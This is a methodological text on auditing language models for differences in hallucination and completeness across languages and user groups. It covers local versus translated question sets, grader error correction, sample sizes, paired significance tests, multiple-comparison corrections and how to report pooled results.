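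Translated questions show whether a change of language changes the answer, but they may not cover what people in a country want to know. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on translated American exam questions and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The rankings agreed closely when the local test covered a similar curriculum (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less when it covered facts about Sweden (0.51).

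Strong models tend to do well on any test, so the researchers also controlled for model size and reading ability in the language. The translated scores still helped to predict results on Swedish university entrance and professional exams, but they did not significantly improve predictions for the test of Swedish facts. That was the only test in which models had to write their own answers, so the format may explain some of the difference.

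Hupkes and Bogoychev wrote 500 local questions in each of 31 languages, and their method would suit most audits:

1. Take passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the language.
2. Have annotators rate how local each topic is, and drop those that are well known worldwide.
3. Ask native speakers to write questions with one short answer.
4. Have different people review the questions.
5. Have two more people answer them, and discard any question on which they reject the reference answer or find an ambiguity.

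A model's score on local questions differed from its score on translated ones by up to 22 points in some languages. The ranking of models barely changed, so translated questions may be good enough for choosing a model but not for deciding which language most needs improvement.

Because local sets can differ in difficulty, the auditor should also translate each one into English and compare the two versions, as Romanou and colleagues did with exam questions. In *MultiLoKo*, GPT-4o scored 3 points higher in the local language than in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24 points higher. Claude's gap may partly reflect formatting, because the scoring required an exact match and chat models often broke the required answer format in English.

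### Scoring abstentions

Before collecting replies, the auditor should write down how to classify each kind of non-answer. "I don't know", a refusal, a blank reply and a reply in the wrong language all leave the user without a usable answer, but for different reasons, so each needs its own code. The rules should also cover borderline cases. A reply such as "I think it's 5 October, but please check" gives an answer and should count as an attempt. A bare list of links should count as an abstention.

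The main measure in a paired audit should be the share of all questions that the model answers falsely, because this keeps every question in the comparison. The share of attempted answers that are false is harder to compare in pairs, because the model may answer a question in one language and not the other. If it attempts 90 questions in English and 45 in Hausa, at most 45 questions have an answer in both languages, and these are probably the easiest for the model in Hausa. The auditor should still report this second rate, but calculate it from all the attempted answers in each language.

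### How many answers an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss a real gap. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the gap is as large as expected, four out of five such audits would detect it. For two groups with error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, tested at the 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

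answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Error rates to tell apart | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 24% | 160 |
| 12% and 18% | 550 |
| 12% and 15% | 2,030 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |

Halving the gap from 6 points to 3 almost quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Rare errors also require large samples. Detecting a doubling in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes over 2,000 answers per group, even though that difference may matter a great deal if the errors concern drug doses.

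The formula assumes independent answers and a perfect grader. Asking both groups the same questions usually reduces the number needed, while grading errors and near-duplicate questions increase it.

### Checking the grader in each group

A grader that works less well in one language can report a gap where none exists. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of false answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true hallucination rate is *r*, the grader reports

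reported rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

In this example, the model hallucinates equally often in both groups.

| Per 100 answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucinations | 10 | 10 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Grader's specificity | 95% | 85% |
| False answers flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Sound answers flagged | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 20.5% |

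The 7-point gap comes entirely from the grader. Most of it comes from false alarms, because sound answers are far more common than false ones.

Grading errors can also hide a gap. Suppose that 10% of answers in group A and 20% in group B are false. The grader wrongly marks 5% of true answers as false in both groups, but it catches 90% of the false answers in A and only 50% in B. The measured rates would be 13.5% for A and 14% for B.

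Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed for medical tests. They write it for the share of correct answers. For hallucinations, it becomes

*r* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A this gives (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, and for group B (0.205 − 0.15)/0.55. Both equal 10%.

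The correction works only if it uses each group's own sensitivity and specificity. Using group A's figures for group B would give (0.205 − 0.05)/0.85, or 18.2%, which makes the false gap larger than it was before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on exam questions and used one set of accuracy figures to correct the grades of both. In one case, the corrected result confidently favoured the weaker model. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, with the same grader. Fiedler didn't compare languages, but a grader's accuracy could easily differ as much between English and Yorùbá.

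Estimating the grader's accuracy adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>false</sub> + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*<sub>sound</sub>] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *f* is the reported rate among *n* graded answers, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and the two *m*s are the numbers of false and sound answers that people labelled to estimate *Se* and *Sp*. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate.

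Suppose an auditor has 900 graded answers per group and a separate random sample of 200 that native speakers have labelled, of which 20 are false. The first row below uses the correction, and the second uses only the human labels.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grader | 10% ± 4.5 | 10% ± 10.4 |
| Human labels alone | 10% ± 4.2 | 10% ± 4.2 |
| Both combined | 10% ± 3.1 | 10% ± 3.9 |

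In this example, the correction removes the false gap but leaves group B's rate so uncertain that the audit could miss a real gap of 10 points. Using the 200 human labels alone gives a better estimate than the correction does, even when the correction is applied to the more accurate grader.

The last row uses PPI++, which performed best in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the error rate among the human-labelled answers. If the grader flags a larger share of those answers than of the rest, the labelled sample probably contains more errors than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is weaker. The labelled sample must resemble the other answers, so the auditor should pick it at random from the audit itself. Lee and colleagues' correction is more useful when the labels come from an earlier audit with a different mix of right and wrong answers,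 provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

The evidence that model graders are worse in low-resource languages is mixed. Burkert and colleagues averaged the scores of three model graders and compared them with the average scores of three people. The correlation was about the same in high-resource languages (0.80) as in low-resource ones (0.78). But on a five-point scale, the graders scored 0.29 points lower than people in high-resource languages and the same as people in low-resource ones. That difference would make high-resource languages look worse than they are and understate a real gap. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to validate a grader for this purpose.

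### When graders disagree

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* how much an audit can depend on the choice of grader. They generated mental-health questions from invented patients, varying gender, race and writing style. Three small medical or general models produced about 29,000 answers, and three small models graded them.

In one task, the graders labeled whether an answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a doctor, or get a test or referral. Their average agreement was only 0.118 by Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance. The Llama grader labeled nearly every answer as advising both home care and a visit, while OLMo and Qwen were much stricter. Those two agreed moderately on home care, with a kappa of 0.48.

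The choice of grader could reverse a conclusion. OLMo's grades indicated that Llama advised patients to see a doctor more often when they gave few details than when they gave many. Qwen's grades of the same answers indicated the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. A researcher using only one of these graders would not have seen the disagreement.

These treatment labels did not differ significantly by gender or race. Differences in hallucinations and omissions were significant only with particular pairs of answering and grading models. The kappa of 0.118 covers only the treatment labels, so it doesn't measure how well the graders agreed on hallucinations. Larger graders would probably agree more, but even better models still need to be checked.

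The set-up may also have made the hallucination grades less reliable. The graders had no reference answers and relied on their own medical knowledge. They also saw the patient's message, including any mention of gender or race, so a difference in grades could come from the grader's reaction to the patient instead of from the answer.

These results suggest some rules for grading:

- Give the grader a reference answer or an official source.
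- Hide the user cue from the grader wherever the right answer doesn't depend on it.
- Use graders from at least two model families, and publish how often they agree in each group.
- Have people label a random sample in every group, since graders can agree and still be wrong.

Many researchers don't follow the third rule. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers, 15 of which used graders from a single model family.

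The grades need checking too. De la Fuente and colleagues had analysts compare the English and Spanish replies to the 25 questions with the largest differences in grades. This works well for finding grading mistakes that exaggerate a gap, but it can't find mistakes that hide one. Checking a random sample of questions would find both kinds.

### Running each prompt more than once

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Repeating each prompt reduces this noise, though with diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

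variance = (*V*<sub>questions</sub> + *V*<sub>runs</sub>/*K*)/*n*

*V*<sub>questions</sub> measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary. *K* is the number of runs and *n* is the number of questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. In this example, additional runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

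With a budget of 1,000 replies, asking 1,000 questions once would therefore give half the variance of asking 250 questions four times. But every new question needs writing, translating and checking, whereas repeating an old one takes only computing time. Repeats are also more useful in a paired comparison, where differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls randomness, just to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

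The auditor should send prompts for all groups in random order and record the date and model version of each. States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of answers to voters' questions, reports that Google AI stopped writing summaries around 2 February 2026 and began returning lists of links, especially for election questions. If an auditor had sent the English prompts in January and the Spanish ones in February, the change would have looked like a language gap.

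### Testing whether a gap is real

The simplest test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)]

*p* is the rate in both groups combined. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The table applies this to the ordinary questions in the election test.

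| Measure | English | Spanish | Replies per language | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all models | 71% | 55% | 900 | 7.0 |
| Outdated or inaccurate, all models | 12% | 18% | 900 | 3.6 |
| Complete, GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 82% | 150 | 1.8 |

The two gaps for all models are far larger than chance would usually produce. GPT-5.5's fall of 7.3 points is not statistically significant, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points in Spanish to a loss of 15.2, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.5 performs equally well in both languages.

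**Paired answers.** That test treats the English and Spanish replies as unrelated, although GPT-5.5 answered the same 150 questions in both languages. McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores questions with the same result in both languages and looks at those that changed. If *b* questions were complete only in English and *c* only in Spanish, then without a real gap each change should be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For 25 or more changes, a good approximation is

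χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. For fewer changes, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes free software that chooses between the two methods automatically.

ISD's published totals for GPT-5.5, 134 complete replies in English and 123 in Spanish, are compatible with very different patterns.

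| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete in both | 120 | 107 |
| Complete only in English | 14 | 27 |
| Complete only in Spanish | 3 | 16 |
| Complete in neither | 13 | 0 |
| McNemar's *p*-value | 0.013 | 0.13 |

Only the first pattern would be significant. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 16 questions completely in English, and the fall is significant if it answered seven or fewer of them completely in Spanish. The second pattern, in which it answered all 16 completely in Spanish, is unlikely because a question that is hard in one language is usually hard in the other. ISD offers its data to researchers, who could count the complete Spanish replies to these questions to find out.

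**Related answers.** The 900 replies per language aren't independent, because six models answered the same 150 questions. If an official website is out of date, several models may repeat the same error. In the extreme case, if all six models always did equally well or badly on a question, 900 replies would carry no more information than 150. The *z* for complete answers would fall from 7.0 to 2.9 and still be significant, but the *z* for outdated or inaccurate answers would fall from 3.6 to 1.5 and no longer be significant.

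Standard errors can be much too small in practice. In Miller's study of a test with 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 answers as independent, but 1.62 when he grouped versions of the same problem together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the published ones.

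Resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, solves this problem without special formulas:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original test. Some questions will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, include all its replies, from every language, model, paraphrase and run.
3. Calculate the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

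The auditor has to decide what counts as one question. Seven of ISD's 15 ordinary questions were the same in every state and the other eight were specific to each state, which makes 87 distinct questions across the ten states. But if models tend to make the same mistake about postal voting in every state, the ten versions of that question should be grouped as one.

**Many comparisons.** An audit that compares 20 languages with English at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false gap, if the tests are independent and no real gaps exist. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. It stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold, and neither that gap nor any after it counts as significant. The table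 shows the correction applied to complete answers from each model in the election test, with *p*-values from the unpaired test.

| Model | Fall in Spanish | *p*-value | Holm's limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 points | Below 0.001 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Muse Spark | 23 points | Below 0.001 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | More than 20 points | Below 0.001 | 0.013 | Yes |
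| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 points | 0.014 | 0.017 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 points | 0.070 | 0.025 | No |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 points | 0.076 | – | No |

Claude's and Grok's falls differ by only 4 points, and the interval around that difference is about 16 points either way, so it would be wrong to conclude that Claude has a language gap and Grok doesn't.

With dozens of languages, Holm's method can be too strict for a first search. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps reported, which suits an auditor who will retest every finding. Either method has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine models' scores on a 14,042-question exam and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant.

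### Reporting results by group

For each group, the report should give the number of questions and how many the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. It should also give the interval around each gap, the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the dates and model versions.

Several organisations may pool their results, such as hospitals that can each test only a few hundred questions. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, recommend adding up the auditors' counts instead of averaging their gaps. When they divided one dataset very unevenly among 20 simulated auditors, many of the auditors found a gap in the wrong direction, but the combined counts gave the right answer.

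Adding up counts can also mislead if the groups received different questions. Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones, in both English and Hindi.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor, easy questions | 40 false of 800 | 10 false of 200 |
| Second auditor, hard questions | 50 false of 200 | 200 false of 800 |
| Combined | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

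Neither auditor found a gap, but their combined counts show a 12-point gap. If Hindi speakers ask harder questions, 21% is a fair estimate of how often they get false answers. But that rate isn't evidence that the model handles Hindi worse. A joint report should therefore include the gap on identical questions as well as the combined rates.

### What audits miss

Most audits send the model a single, cleanly written question without any information about the user. Real users misspell words, mix languages, ask follow-up questions and have chat histories, any of which could widen or narrow a gap. Testing real conversations would help, but people in different groups ask about different things, so the auditor loses the control that paired prompts provide. The best approach is probably to collect real questions with permission, remove personal details and turn a sample of them into paired prompts.

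Auditing intersecting groups takes very large samples. Five languages, three levels of education and two genders make 30 groups, which would take 16,500 answers at 550 each. With 550 answers per group, an auditor can compare two groups, but testing whether the language gap is 6 points wider for less educated users takes about twice as many answers in each of the four groups involved. An audit that leaves out these tests can miss the worst cases. In the biography experiments, the combination of little education and foreign nationality lowered Claude 3 Opus's accuracy far more than either trait alone. An auditor with a limited budget could choose two or three combinations in advance, based on who is most likely to be harmed.

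Some languages have no reliable grader. The 33 papers in the review of model graders covered no Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages, and only three from sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá). For such languages, a small audit by native speakers is better than a large one with an untested grader. If the speakers check 100 random answers and find 20 false ones, the true rate is probably between about 12% and 28%. That range is too wide to rank models, but enough to show that a service with a 3% error rate in English is much less reliable in that language.

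An auditor who needs to know whether the law requires results broken down by language or group should check the text currently in force. In Europe, the auditor can start with the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), but the 2024 wording may be out of date because EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a consolidated version dated 27 July 2026.

The auditor also has to check which measure of fairness a rule uses. Biswas and colleagues' method measures demographic parity, which requires a system to give positive decisions to two groups at the same rate. A system that flags 10% of comments from each group as abusive would pass, even if 90% of the flags were correct for one group and only 50% for the other.
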